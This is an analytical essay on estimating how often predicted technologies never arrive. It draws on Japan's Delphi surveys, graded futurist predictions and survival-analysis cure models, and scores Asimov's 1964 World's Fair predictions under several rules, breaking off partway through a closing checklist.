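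The institute's summary does not give the number of topics of each type. The institute's procedure may have raised the 70% total for full and partial realisation. Evaluators first looked for press releases and news articles showing that a topic had come true. They then sent outside experts a questionnaire, mainly about the topics they had marked as unrealised or unknown. Topics wrongly marked as unrealised were therefore more likely to be rechecked than topics wrongly marked as realised. If each round wrongly marked as realised 10% of the unrealised topics it considered, two rounds would wrongly mark 19% of them. A final round of expert meetings reviewed both realised and unrealised verdicts, which should have removed some of these errors.

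Experts are most likely to grade diffusion topics as "partial". In its earlier study, the institute explains that these topics are hard to evaluate because their success depends on social conditions. The wording also makes them hard to grade, since "widely used" usually comes without a number. An expert who knows that some hospitals use a device and others don't can avoid choosing a cut-off by calling the topic partially realised.

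The 16% to 36% range can also be too high as a measure of whether technologies exist, because diffusion topics predict how widely a technology will be used. One topic in the 1992 survey predicted that Japanese surgeons would perform organ transplants about as often as surgeons in Europe and the United States then did. The panels marked it unrealised and blamed social problems. Surgeons had already been transplanting organs for decades, so the prediction failed on how often they did so in Japan. Another unrealised topic predicted wide medical use of a type of adjustable laser, and the panels blamed cost. Counting such topics as technologies that never arrived overstates non-arrival, even under the lenient rule.

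### Graders who disagree

The futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86% of his predictions were correct, and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure in an article. The programmer who scored the predictions of several well-known futurists in 2022 checked those in the Wikipedia list Diamandis had cited and found that only 7% were correct.

Diamandis explained that the higher figure includes 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning that they were off by a year or two. Without those 12, the score is 78%, so leniency about dates accounts for only eight points of a gap of nearly 80.

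Part of the remaining gap may come from the choice of predictions, since the programmer graded 59 and Kurzweil graded 147. But if the 59 were drawn from the 147, this can't explain the whole gap. The 55 predictions the programmer judged to be failures would then leave at most 92 successes among the 147, or 63%, so the two graders would have disagreed about at least 35 predictions.

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year. A programmer accused him of rounding up, and put the increase at about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Anyone who rounds up like this when grading predictions will count many more of them as fulfilled. But the programmer was writing to show which forecasting methods fail, and may have been inclined to count doubtful cases as failures.

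A third set of grades came from volunteers whom the researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited to assess predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They could mark a prediction as weakly true or weakly false as well as true or false. According to Karnofsky's summary, true and weakly true grades were about as common as false and weakly false ones for the predictions about 2009. For the predictions about 2019, false and weakly false grades outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one, so close to 75% of the decided cases failed. If only the predictions marked as outright false count as failures, the share for 2019 is 52%.

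These figures measure whether Kurzweil's predictions came true by or near their dates, not how many of the technologies will never arrive. In the first assessment, a device predicted for 2009 that appeared in 2015 was a failure. Kurzweil allowed a delay of two years when he scored his own predictions. Anyone estimating how many technologies never arrive has to grade the predictions again, allowing a delay of any length.

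### Cases that nobody can score

Some predictions remain unclear even after careful reading. Arb Research labelled these "ambiguous/near-miss" in its study of the Big Three science fiction writers. According to Karnofsky, Clarke had 129 correct predictions, 148 incorrect ones and 48 in this group. The table shows how the share of incorrect predictions changes under three ways of treating such cases.

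| Predictions | Correct / incorrect / unclear | Unclear cases dropped | Counted as correct | Counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, all | 129 / 148 / 48 | 53% | 46% | 60% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 / 41 / 7 | 68% | 61% | 72% |
| Asimov, all | 23 / 29 / 14 | 56% | 44% | 65% |
| Asimov, technology only | 11 / 4 / 8 | 27% | 17% | 52% |

Dropping the unclear cases gives the same failure rate as assuming that they fail as often as the clear ones. For Clarke, that means assuming about 26 of the 48 were wrong. This would be reasonable if predictions were unclear for reasons unrelated to their success, such as bad phrasing. But a prediction can also be marked unclear because it was a near miss, meaning that the grader knows the outcome and the prediction almost came true. If most of the 48 are near misses, a compiler who accepts partial arrival should count them as successes, and the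 failure rate is closer to 46% than to 53%.

The last row shows why the number of dropped cases should always appear beside the rate. Asimov's 27% failure rate leaves out eight of his 23 technology predictions, which the grader couldn't classify. If all eight were wrong, the rate would be 52%.

A technology whose prediction is marked "incorrect" in these data may still have arrived. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by about 1983, and Arb marked this incorrect. Two American landers reached Mars in 1976, and several rovers have driven across it since, so Clarke was wrong about the number and the date but the technology did arrive. The 46% to 60% range is therefore how often Clarke was mistaken, and the share of his technologies that never arrived is probably a good deal lower.

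### Choosing and reporting a criterion

The threshold for past technologies should match the one in the forecast. Someone estimating whether anybody will ever build AGI needs to know how many predicted technologies never reached a working prototype. The Forecasting Research Institute's question was about a commercially available system, so its closest match is a first sale. An economist forecasting the effect of AGI on wages should count only technologies that came into widespread use, and should expect a higher rate of non-arrival. In the Japanese surveys, a forecaster can get closer to the right threshold by selecting only topics about one stage, such as development. About 310 topics in the 1992 survey concerned development, which is enough for a useful estimate if whoever compiles the reference class can obtain their individual grades.

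When the data contain partial or unclear cases, the compiler should report two rates, one with all of them counted as arrivals and one with none. For the 1992 survey these are 32% and 90%. The range is wide, but reporting only the midpoint, 61%, would hide the decision to give every partial case half credit, which readers might reject. Half credit makes sense only if about half of these cases meet the threshold that the forecaster cares about.

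The compiler can find out whether they do by regrading a random sample of the partially realised topics under one clear threshold. If 30 of 50 meet it, the estimated unrealised share for the whole survey is 32% + 0.4 × 58%, or about 55%. With a sample of 50, the margin of error on the 60% that passed is about 14 percentage points. Because partial cases make up 58% of the survey, this becomes about eight points on the final rate, giving a range of 47% to 63%. That range is 16 points wide, compared with 58 before the regrading.

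Two people should grade every case without seeing each other's scores or knowing what result the compiler expects. Removing the predictor's name helps too, since a grader may be generous to Clarke and harsh to Kurzweil. The compiler can rarely hide how a technology turned out, so the written criterion has to be precise enough to limit the influence of hindsight.

The graders should compare their scores case by case, because they can reach the same total and still disagree about many technologies. Suppose two people grade 100 technologies and each marks 30 as not having arrived, but only 20 technologies are on both lists. Each list then has ten technologies that the other doesn't, so the graders disagree about a fifth of the cases. The non-arrival rate is 20% if both graders must mark a technology as not having arrived, and 40% if one is enough.

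Statisticians often summarise such results with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. These two graders agree on 80% of cases. Two people who each failed 30% of the technologies at random would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Kappa is (80 − 58) / (100 − 58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With a value that low, the criterion probably needs rewriting before anyone uses it to calculate a base rate.

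## Telling "never" from "not yet"

Two graders can agree that a technology has not arrived without knowing whether it ever will. The gap between the unrealised share (U) and the never share (π) consists of technologies that are late but will still arrive. Its size depends on how long the compiler has waited and how quickly that kind of technology arrives.

### Open cases

Statisticians call a case censored if the event has not happened by the time observation ends. For each case, they record the time until the event or the end of observation, whichever came first, and note which it was. *A multiple imputation approach to distinguish curative from life-prolonging effects* (2024) describes this method for medical trials. A technology predicted in 1971 that had not arrived by 2004 has a waiting time of "more than 33 years". Counting it as a failure would assume that it will never arrive, while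 excluding it would discard the evidence that 33 years were not enough.

Suppose a list has ten technologies predicted 50 years ago and ten predicted 20 years ago. Five in each group arrived within 20 years, and two more of the older ones arrived later. Eight of the 20 are still missing, so U is 40%, but five of those eight have had only 20 years to arrive. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the usual way to correct for this. Half of the 20 technologies were missing after 20 years, and three of the five older ones missing then were still missing after 50. Multiplying 1/2 by 3/5 gives 30%, which estimates the share that would be missing if the whole list had had 50 years.

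The calculation assumes that the younger technologies will do as well after their twentieth year as the older ones did. *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022) calls the general form of this assumption independent censoring. The assumption fails if the newer predictions are harder, as they were in the Japanese surveys.

### From the unrealised share to the never share

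Let S(t) be the share of eventual arrivals that are still to come at time t. The technologies missing at t are those that never arrive, plus the late part of those that do:

U = π + (1 − π)S(t)

Solving for π gives

π = (U − S(t)) / (1 − S(t))

Suppose 37% of the technologies on a list are still missing after 50 years. To find π we need S(50), which depends on how long arrivals take. The simplest assumption is that a technology that will eventually arrive has the same chance of arriving in each year that it is still missing. Waiting times are then exponential, and S(t) = e^(−t/m), where m is the mean wait.

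| Mean wait of those that arrive | Still to come after 50 years, S(50) | Never share π if U = 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 37% |
| 20 years | 8% | 31% |
| 30 years | 19% | 22% |
| 40 years | 29% | 12% |
| 50 years | 37% | about 0% |

The same observation is therefore compatible with nearly a third of predicted technologies never arriving and with all of them arriving eventually. Looking at other dates helps distinguish these possibilities. With a mean wait of 20 years and a never share of 31%, we would expect about 51% of the list to be missing after 25 years and 32% after 100. With a mean wait of 50 years and a never share of zero, the figures are 61% and 14%.

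The equation also limits the error from using U in place of π. U exceeds π by (1 − π)S(t), which can't be more than S(t). If 95% of eventual arrivals have already happened, U is at most five percentage points too high. If waiting times are exponential, reaching 95% takes about three times the mean wait, or 60 years for a mean of 20 years and 150 years for a mean of 50.

### When data can settle it

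A mixture cure model estimates π and the arrival curve together, using the dates of the arrivals and the waiting times of the open cases. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces the standard version to Boag (1949) and Berkson and Gage (1952).

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish whether such a model is identifiable, meaning that only one set of values fits, given its mathematical form from whether it is identifiable given what the observed data can support. A forecaster who assumes exponential waits can get a precise-looking π from twenty years of data, because the assumed curve fixes what happens after year 20, even though the data have not confirmed that part of the curve.

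The data can determine π only if follow-up is long enough. *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines* (2013) defines follow-up as long enough when the longest observation exceeds the longest time that any susceptible case takes to have its event. For technologies, that means watching until the slowest one that will ever arrive has arrived. Nobody knows when that is, so analysts usually look for a plateau, which Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, describe as a long flat stretch of the Kaplan–Meier curve that contains many open cases.

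A flat stretch doesn't prove that the remaining technologies will never arrive. Suppose 69 of 100 technologies arrive after a mean wait of 20 years and the other 31 never do. After 50 years, about 37 have not arrived. If the 31 instead arrive after a mean wait of 1,000 years, the figure is about 35, and no realistic list could distinguish the two cases. Yuen and Musta therefore test for "practically" sufficient follow-up, which allows for a small remainder of very late events. This is good enough for a forecaster who cares about the next century or two.

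Mixing fields creates a more practical problem, because follow-up can be sufficient for the pooled data and still too short for some subgroups, as *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) warns. A pooled curve of software and energy technologies could flatten because the software has finished arriving, even though the energy technologies have barely started to. Whoever compiles the reference class should check each field separately, beginning with the slowest.

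Data with short follow-up can still be useful. In the type of cure model that the 2013 paper studies, analysts can still estimate how a factor changes the chance of cure, provided that the timing depends on other factors. By analogy, someone compiling predictions might learn that transport predictions are more likely than health predictions to never come true, without learning the rate for either.

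### A plateau in the Japanese surveys

Yokoo reported an apparent plateau in Japan's first five Delphi surveys. By 2009 about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part, and the unrealised share, about 30%, was no smaller in older surveys. Yokoo's English article concludes that the unrealised topics can't be realised within tens of years, or have become obsolete or meaningless. The Japanese original says only that they did not come true over a period of decades or had lost their meaning. Neither version rules out later arrival, so the 30% is not necessarily π.

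The comparison also uses five lists checked at one date, but a survival curve needs one list checked at several dates. Suppose 30% of the 1971 topics will never arrive and the rest have arrived, while 10% of the 1992 topics will never arrive and another 20% are late. Both surveys then show 30% missing, so a level line across the surveys is not evidence that arrivals have plateaued. Yokoo notes that the first two surveys had many topics with a social side, which more often failed for lack of demand, so the share of topics that will never arrive could well have differed between surveys.

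The choice of which topics to count helped flatten the line in an earlier evaluation. NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005) explains how, in 2004, analysts evaluated topics from the first four surveys. They counted every topic that experts had expected before 2005. Of the topics expected in 2005 or later, they counted those that had arrived early and left out those still open. The 1987 survey had 202 topics in this later group, of which analysts counted the 64 that had arrived early and left out the other 138.

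This group therefore supplied 64 successes and no failures. The unrealised share of the 1987 survey would rise from 34% to 36% if all 202 topics were left out, and to 42% if all were included. The table applies the second correction to all four surveys, assuming the same rule explains the smaller gaps in the first three. Partial realisation counts as arrival throughout. The first column of results comes from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011).

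| Survey | Missing about 20 years on | Missing in 2004, topics analysed | Missing in 2004, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 36% (in 1989) | 31% | 34% |
| 1977 | 16% (in 1994) | 32% | 34% |
| 1982 | 29% (in 1999) | 27% | 32% |
| 1987 | 29% (in 2004) | 34% | 42% |

In the last column, the youngest survey does clearly worse than the other three, as expected if some of its topics were only late. But the three older surveys, then between 22 and 33 years old, are all still at about a third. Yokoo's 2009 percentages are also based only on "target topics", so they may have the same fault.

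Following one survey through time is a better test, and the 1971 survey seems to support Yokoo. In 1989, 36% of its topics had not arrived. If all of them were eventually going to arrive, with exponentially distributed waits, only 15% would still have been missing by 2004, but graders found 31%. Both observations fit a model in which about 30% of topics never arrive and the rest take about seven years on average.

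The 1977 survey shows that this fit is weak evidence. Its unrealised share rose from 16% in 1994 to 32% in 2004, although a technology that has arrived can't later become unrealised. The fully realised share rose from 21% to 27% while the partially realised share fell from 63% to 41%, so the later assessment must have been much stricter about partial cases, either in its grading or in its selection of topics. If a 16-point change also affected the 1971 survey, its comparable figure for 2004 would be 15%, exactly the figure expected if the never share is zero.

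How long topics had been overdue matters too. NISTEP found that in three of the four surveys, about 90% of topics expected within ten years had come true by 2004, compared with about 30% of those expected 25 to 30 years ahead. The distant topics were presumably harder, but they also had less time after their expected dates to come true. By 2004, a topic from 1971 that experts expected in 1980 had been given 24 extra years, while one expected in 1999 had been given five.

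The fields also progressed at very different speeds. Experts in the 1992 survey expected 46 life-science topics to be realised only in 2010 or later, but graders judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, which also had many distant topics, only one or two were realised early. If a third of all topics are still unrealised, some fields may be close to the share they will eventually realise while others are far below it.

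### Checking the unrealised topics again

Reassessing topics already marked as unrealised would avoid most of these difficulties. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) assessed 1,596 topics, including 147 from the 1992 survey that graders had marked as unrealised in 2009. The institute's summary does not report results for those 147 separately.

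The overall realisation rate of about 70% isn't enough to work out how many of the 147 topics arrived. If none did, about 77% of the other topics must have arrived, and if all did, about 67% must have, and both figures are believable.

The missing number would help test whether Yokoo's plateau lasts. If none of the 147 had arrived in the roughly twelve years between the gradings, the true rate of late arrival over that period would probably be below about 2%, and the plateau would look lasting. If 44 (30%) had arrived, the plateau would have been only a pause.

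Even then, the 147 would be a biased sample. If the 32% unrealised share applied to all 1,149 topics in the 1992 survey, about 370 were still unrealised in 2009. The institute describes the 147 as standalone topics, apparently because the next two surveys did not repeat them. Panels are more likely to drop an idea that has stopped looking promising, so the topics they repeated probably had a better chance than the 147 of being realised late.

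Some of the 2009 verdicts are now out of date. Yokoo lists thirteen important topics from the 1992 survey that experts had expected by 2009 but that were still missing then. One was a mass storage device that writes more than a gigabyte per second, which ordinary solid-state drives now do. Another was long-distance coherent optical communication, which encodes data in the phase of light as well as its brightness. Network operators now use it routinely. The graders had blamed technical difficulty for both, and a forecaster who had read the 30% as "impossible" would have been wrong about at least these two. Thirteen hand-picked examples are too few to estimate how often technologies arrive late, and others on the list, such as a vaccine against HIV, are still missing.

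### Why technologies are missing

The reason a technology is missing is some evidence of whether it will stay missing. The Japanese graders could attribute a failure to technical problems, social problems, cost, a rival technology or low demand. Technical problems were the most common reason overall, and they accounted for more than 75% of the failures in medicine and health care. But this category combines technologies that physics forbids with technologies that people are still working on, and that distinction matters most for π.

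A perpetual motion machine will never arrive unless the laws of thermodynamics are wrong. Expert panels rarely list technologies that physics forbids. Industrial use of room-temperature superconductors was one of the thirteen missing topics, but no known law rules it out.

Some overdue technologies are still being pursued. Experts surveyed in 1977 expected that by 1993 there would be a way to stop cancers from spreading. Later surveys gave two dates, depending on the field: 1999 or 2003 in the 1982 survey, 2002 or 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 or 2011 in the 1992 survey. The goal was always 15 to 21 years away. That is a reason to distrust the dates, but only weak evidence that nobody will reach the goal. Long waits can also end abruptly. Experts in the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February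 1997, shortly after the experts had answered.

A **superseded** technology, whose job has gone to a rival, usually stays unrealised because few people will pay to finish it. Yokoo's English article attributes about 30% of all failures in the fourth and fifth surveys to rival technologies, but the Japanese original applies that figure only to communications. The 1987 survey had 53 communications topics, so 30% of the failures among them is at most 16 topics. Treating 30% of all failures as superseded cuts that survey's unrealised share from 34% to 24% when scored by function, which is therefore much too large a reduction.

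High cost is easier to reverse than some other reasons for a technology's absence, because prices change. Graders in 2009 blamed cost for the absence of power stations that turn coal into gas and burn it in a combined gas and steam cycle, but one at Nakoso in Japan began commercial operation in 2013. The graders also blamed cost for the absence of deep-sea mining, whose prospects rise and fall with metal prices.

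**Unwanted.** Demand can appear when another technology changes what a product is good for. Respondents to the 1977 survey predicted practical programming by voice, and graders later attributed its absence to low demand. People can now describe a program aloud to an AI model that then writes it. For most gadgets, though, the lack of demand is probably permanent, and Yokoo found that experts had tended to rate topics that lacked demand as less important from the start.

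**Blocked by society or government.** Graders said Japan had no working disposal of high-level nuclear waste because of social problems. A later government can lift a ban or find a site, so a technology blocked for political reasons may still arrive if the politics change.

A compiler can use these reasons to turn U into a rough estimate of π. Suppose 30 of 100 predicted technologies have not arrived: three are physically impossible, six superseded, six too costly, five unwanted and ten still pursued. If the compiler gives these groups chances of 0%, 10%, 40%, 20% and 60% of arriving eventually, the expected number of late arrivals is 0 + 0.6 + 2.4 + 1 + 6 = 10, leaving 20 that never arrive, so π is about 20%. The chances are judgements, but other people can examine and dispute each one, which is harder to do with an assumed mean wait.

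### Missed dates

Studies of forecasting accuracy can make technologies look far less likely to arrive than they are. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rate in that study as 38% to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

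The second figure implies that 86% of forecasts failed, not that 86% of the technologies never arrived. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2020, the horizon is 20 years and the window runs from 2014 to 2026. A technology that appeared in 2012 or 2028 would count as a miss, and so would one that never appears. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it, so many of the misses may have been technologies that came early.

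The same study found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates, but expert forecasts had the highest number of events that actually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. A reference class built from expert surveys could therefore have a low share of technologies that never arrive, even if most of the predicted dates are wrong.

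Other studies use a deadline instead of a window. Kott and Perconti counted a military technology as a success if it existed in 2020 or earlier, so early arrivals passed and late ones failed. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the 100 innovations in Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* "good and timely". An innovation that first went on sale in 2003 would fail that test. As with Kurzweil's predictions, anyone estimating a base rate of non-arrival would first have to regrade the misses.

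Surveys can also offer "never" as an answer. In its eighth survey, NISTEP gave experts the options "will not be realised" and "don't know" as well as a list of periods, the last of which was 2036 or later. Once the survey's forecast period ends in 2035, a compiler could check whether the topics with the most "will not be realised" answers are the ones still unrealised.

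## A worked example: scoring one list from 1964 under different rules

Isaac Asimov's *Visit to the World’s Fair of 2014* (1964) is short enough to score completely. After visiting the New York World's Fair, Asimov described in *The New York Times* what people might find at a similar fair fifty years later. Journalists checked many of his predictions in 2014. The share of his predicted machines still missing in late 2026 ranges from 0% to 71%, depending on the scoring rules.

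### Choosing the predictions

The compiler needs the whole essay, because many people know it only from an excerpt. Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov Predicts in 1964 What the World Will Look Like* (2025) leaves out moon colonies, underground and underwater homes, moving sidewalks and fusion power. It also leaves out two successes, the desert solar stations and the unmanned landings on Mars. Econlib (2013) marked Asimov's predictions one by one but worked from Open Culture's selection, so its marks don't cover the moon colonies.

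For this example, a prediction goes on the list if it describes a machine or installation and Asimov expected a working version by 2014, either in use or at the fair. Models and films at the fair don't count, which rules out solar power stations in space. Predictions that only concern quantity, such as fission plants supplying more than half of humanity's power, don't count either. Hovering cars and hovering boats count as one entry, because the same invention would fulfil both predictions.

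Eighteen machines pass, but the reviews that supply the 2014 evidence below don't grade four of them: polarised windows, compressed-air tubes for goods, laser links for calls to the moon, and mechanical replacements for failing organs. That leaves 14.

The rule also excludes places to live and things to eat, so moon colonies, underground houses, underwater housing and algae foods are not on the list. This is arguably justified, since Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) attributes the absence of moon colonies and algae steaks to a lack of will or desire, not technology. But anyone who writes such a rule today already knows that nobody lives on the moon, so the effect of the exclusion needs calculating too.

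### What had happened by 2014 and 2026

Most of the 2014 evidence comes from Scientific American, BBC's *World's Fair* (2014), Digital Trends' *10 predictions that Isaac Asimov got right 50 years ago* and *Sci-fi writer Isaac Asimov predicted the world of 2014 in 1964* (Vincent, 2014). For late 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) covers driverless cars. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) and *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) cover fusion.

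| What Asimov predicted | Status in 2014 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and ceilings that glow in changeable colours, in common use | Vincent: the technology exists, as in colour-changing bulbs | Not rechecked |
| A kitchen unit that cooks a breakfast ordered the night before | Digital Trends: automatic coffee makers, but no automatic egg scramblers | Not rechecked |
| Robots for house and garden, neither common nor very good | Digital Trends: robots vacuum floors and mow lawns | Not rechecked |
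| Cordless appliances with radioisotope batteries | Digital Trends: many wireless devices, none with these batteries | Not rechecked |
| An experimental fusion power plant or two | BBC: still in the future, with a large reactor planned for 2028 | Shankland: one machine has achieved net fusion energy |
| Large solar power stations in deserts | Scientific American: slow to arrive, but construction has begun | In routine use on several continents |
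| Ground vehicles that hover on jets of air | BBC: hovercraft have not caught on | Not rechecked |
| Cars with "robot-brains" that drive to a set destination | Vincent: in testing, not in wide use | Compton: driverless taxis in 14 cities |
| Moving sidewalks in city centres | Scientific American: in airports, but not on city streets | Not rechecked |
| Telephones that show the other person | Digital Trends: video calls are fairly ubiquitous | Not rechecked |
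| Direct dialling to anywhere on earth by synchronous satellite | BBC: callers can dial Antarctica | Not rechecked |
| Unmanned landings on Mars | Digital Trends: several, beginning in 1976 | Not rechecked |
| Wall screens in place of ordinary televisions | BBC: flat screens have replaced traditional sets | Not rechecked |
| Transparent cubes for 3-D television | BBC: 3-D sets exist, but not as cubes, and viewers shrugged | Not rechecked |

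The solar entry for 2026 is based on general knowledge. The 11 machines marked "not rechecked" keep their 2014 scores. Because arrival is permanent, keeping those scores can make the 2026 shares too high but not too low.

### Four sets of scores

Scoring by form requires Asimov's own design, while scoring by function allows any substitute. Under the lenient criterion, a rare, expensive or incomplete version is enough. The strict criterion requires a machine that does the whole job and that its intended users use routinely.

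Under the strict criterion, a scorer judges the technology rather than Asimov's forecast. Robots therefore count as missing, even though he correctly predicted that they would be neither common nor very good.

| Machine | Form, lenient | Form, strict | Function, lenient | Function, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing panels | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Automatic kitchen | No | No | Yes | No |
| House and garden robots | Yes | No | Yes | No |
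| Radioisotope appliances | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fusion plant | Yes | No | By 2026 | No |
| Desert solar stations | Yes | By 2026 | Yes | By 2026 |
| Hovering vehicles | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Robot-brain cars | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| City moving sidewalks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Picture phones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite dialling | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mars landers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
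| Wall screens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3-D cubes | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Unrealised in 2014** | **3 of 14 (21%)** | **11 of 14 (79%)** | **1 of 14 (7%)** | **10 of 14 (71%)** |
| **Unrealised in late 2026** | **3 of 14 (21%)** | **10 of 14 (71%)** | **0 of 14 (0%)** | **9 of 14 (64%)** |

Several of these scores are debatable. Experimental fusion reactors had been running for decades by 2014, so a lenient scorer can say that the form existed, but none had achieved net fusion energy, which means releasing more energy than the machine delivers to its fuel target. One machine has since done so, but it is not a power station, and Marshall describes fusion as still unproven at commercial scale. Fusion therefore passes by function only under the lenient criterion. The count of one machine comes from Shankland, who was writing for Commonwealth Fusion Systems. That company is building its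 own fusion machine, so it has little reason to understate how many have succeeded.

Satellite dialling fails the strict test on form because most long-distance calls travel through cables, although callers can still reach Antarctica. The 3-D cube could be scored differently, since laboratories have built displays that draw an image inside a glass volume. Counting one of these as a television would lower the figure in the first column from 21% to 14%. Driverless cars remain a "no" under the strict criterion because they serve only some cities. Changing that to a "yes" would lower both strict shares by seven points.

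### Which choice matters most

The next table shows how much each choice raises the unrealised share. It uses the late-2026 scores, except where the date is the choice being tested. Each effect depends on the other rules applied, so the table gives its smallest and largest size.

| Choice | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Strict criterion instead of lenient | 50 points | 64 points |
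| Form instead of function | 7 points | 21 points |
| Checking in 2014 instead of 2026 | 0 points | 7 points |
| Adding the four excluded places and foods | 1 point | 8 points |

The arrival criterion affects the score far more than anything else. Six technologies account for most of its effect, 43 points under either definition: glowing panels, robots, the fusion plant, hovering vehicles, driverless cars and moving sidewalks. Each exists somewhere, but none is routinely used in the way Asimov described. Scientific American put such cases in a separate category for technologies that are feasible but not yet commonplace.

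Scoring by function instead of form changes three scores under the lenient criterion (the kitchen, the radioisotope appliances and the cubes) but only one, satellite dialling, under the strict criterion. Cordless drills do what Asimov wanted without the radioisotope batteries he predicted, so a lenient scorer who goes by function counts the appliance prediction as correct. A strict scorer doesn't, because refrigerators and ovens still have cords.

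Waiting twelve more years changed only the scores for solar stations and fusion. Rechecking the other 11 machines would probably show a larger effect.

The last row of the table assumes that a strict scorer marks all four excluded items as missing. A lenient scorer would mark only moon colonies as missing, since a few underground houses, underwater hotels and algae foods exist. Leaving these items out therefore made the list look slightly more successful. The four machines without a 2014 review could matter more. Under the strict criterion by function, the 2026 share would be 50% if all four had arrived and 72% if none had.

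### What journalists' selections imply

Warzel and Herrman (2013) compiled a list for BuzzFeed of what Asimov got right. It includes ten of the 14 machines. A reader who used this list as a reference class would find no machines that failed to arrive.

Seven of the ten machines on Warzel and Herrman's list were missing in 2014 under the strict criterion by function. That is 70%, almost the same as the 71% for all 14 machines. The list includes seven of the ten missing machines and three of the four that had arrived, so the retention ratio is 0.70 / 0.75, or about 0.93, and their choice of machines hardly favoured successes. Their 0% came from generous grading and from cutting some of the quotations. For example, they quote Asimov's prediction that appliances would have no electric cords, but leave out the radioisotope batteries that would power them. They also credit him with predicting transport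 that barely touches the ground, then list cars on jets of air among his mistakes, although the jets were his explanation of how that transport would work.

A selection of misses gives the opposite result. A Vice article argues that Asimov's vision was wildly off, citing a moon colony, worldwide population control, algae bars and machines that cook personalised meals. A reference class of those four has a failure rate of 100%. Only the last is among the 14 machines, so that rate comes mostly from which predictions were chosen. Vice concedes a few hits, including driverless cars, and says favourable lists are more common because a genius who foresaw the present makes a good story.

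Reviews that include both hits and misses also produce different failure rates. Digital Trends counts ten predictions right and five wrong, a failure rate of 33%. In *The Wonders Of The Year 2014, As Told By Isaac Asimov*, written for NPR, Block and Cornish (2014) judged the essay slightly more wrong than right, which implies a failure rate a little over 50%.

Some of these reviewers read the same sentence and reached opposite verdicts. The BBC marks the robot prediction as right because no robot could yet rival a fictional housemaid. Digital Trends marks it wrong because robots had become better than Asimov expected, so its list of failed predictions includes a technology that exceeded its forecast. The two also disagree about fusion. Digital Trends calls that prediction "totally true" and wrongly adds that scientists have achieved cold fusion.

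### From the unrealised share to a never share

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate π, the share of such machines that will never come into routine use, judged by function. The unrealised share U is 64% after 62 years, but some of the nine missing machines may only be late. The formula π = (U − S(t)) / (1 − S(t)) corrects for the late ones, but to use it the forecaster needs a value for S(62), the share of eventual arrivals still to come after 62 years.

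The essay doesn't give that number, so both distributions below are assumptions. If waiting times are exponential with a mean of 30 years, S(62) is 13% and π is 59%. If the mean is 60 years, S(62) is 36% and π is 45%.

The scores for 2014 can't show which assumption is better. With a mean of 30 years, we would expect 9.4 of the 14 machines to be missing after 50 years, and with a mean of 60 years, 9.6. The actual number was ten.

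The same two assumptions give a π of 10% and zero when applied to the lenient score by form, 21%. The formula actually gives a negative number for the second, because a 60-year mean implies more missing machines than there are. Here π is the share of machines that nobody will ever build in Asimov's form, even badly, so it measures something different from the 45% to 59%.

### How little 14 items can establish

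If the 14 machines were a random sample from a large population of predictions, the 95% confidence interval around 9 of 14 would run from 39% to 84%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Using both ends of that interval in the two distributions gives never shares from 5% to 81%, a range so wide that a forecaster could have guessed it without the list.

The confidence interval is 45 points wide, and the 2026 estimate varies by 71 points across the four sets of rules. A longer list would narrow only the confidence interval. With 1,400 machines and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about five points, but the estimate would still range from 0% under lenient scoring by function to 71% under strict scoring by form.

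Even 45 points is too narrow, because these machines are not a random sample. Three of them are kinds of screen, and all 14 come from one article Asimov wrote about one visit. Gizmodo's *Asimov’s 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative For 1964* argues that popular futurists had already promised everything in the article. If so, the list reflects the popular ideas of the early 1960s more than Asimov's judgement, and pooling it with other articles from the period would largely count the same ideas again.

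### A checklist for published base rates

Anyone who meets a claim that some percentage of predicted technologies never arrived can ask seven questions about it.

1. **Where did the predictions come from?** The compiler should name the documents and say whether they were read in full. Marks based on an excerpt depend on whoever made the excerpt.

2. **What rule put a prediction on the list?** Look for the number of exclusions, then recalculate the rate with all of them counted as arrivals and again with none.

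3. **Is the original wording there?** Digital Trends rejected Asimov's hovering vehicles on the ground that flying cars "still aren't a thing", but he had put them a foot or two above the road.

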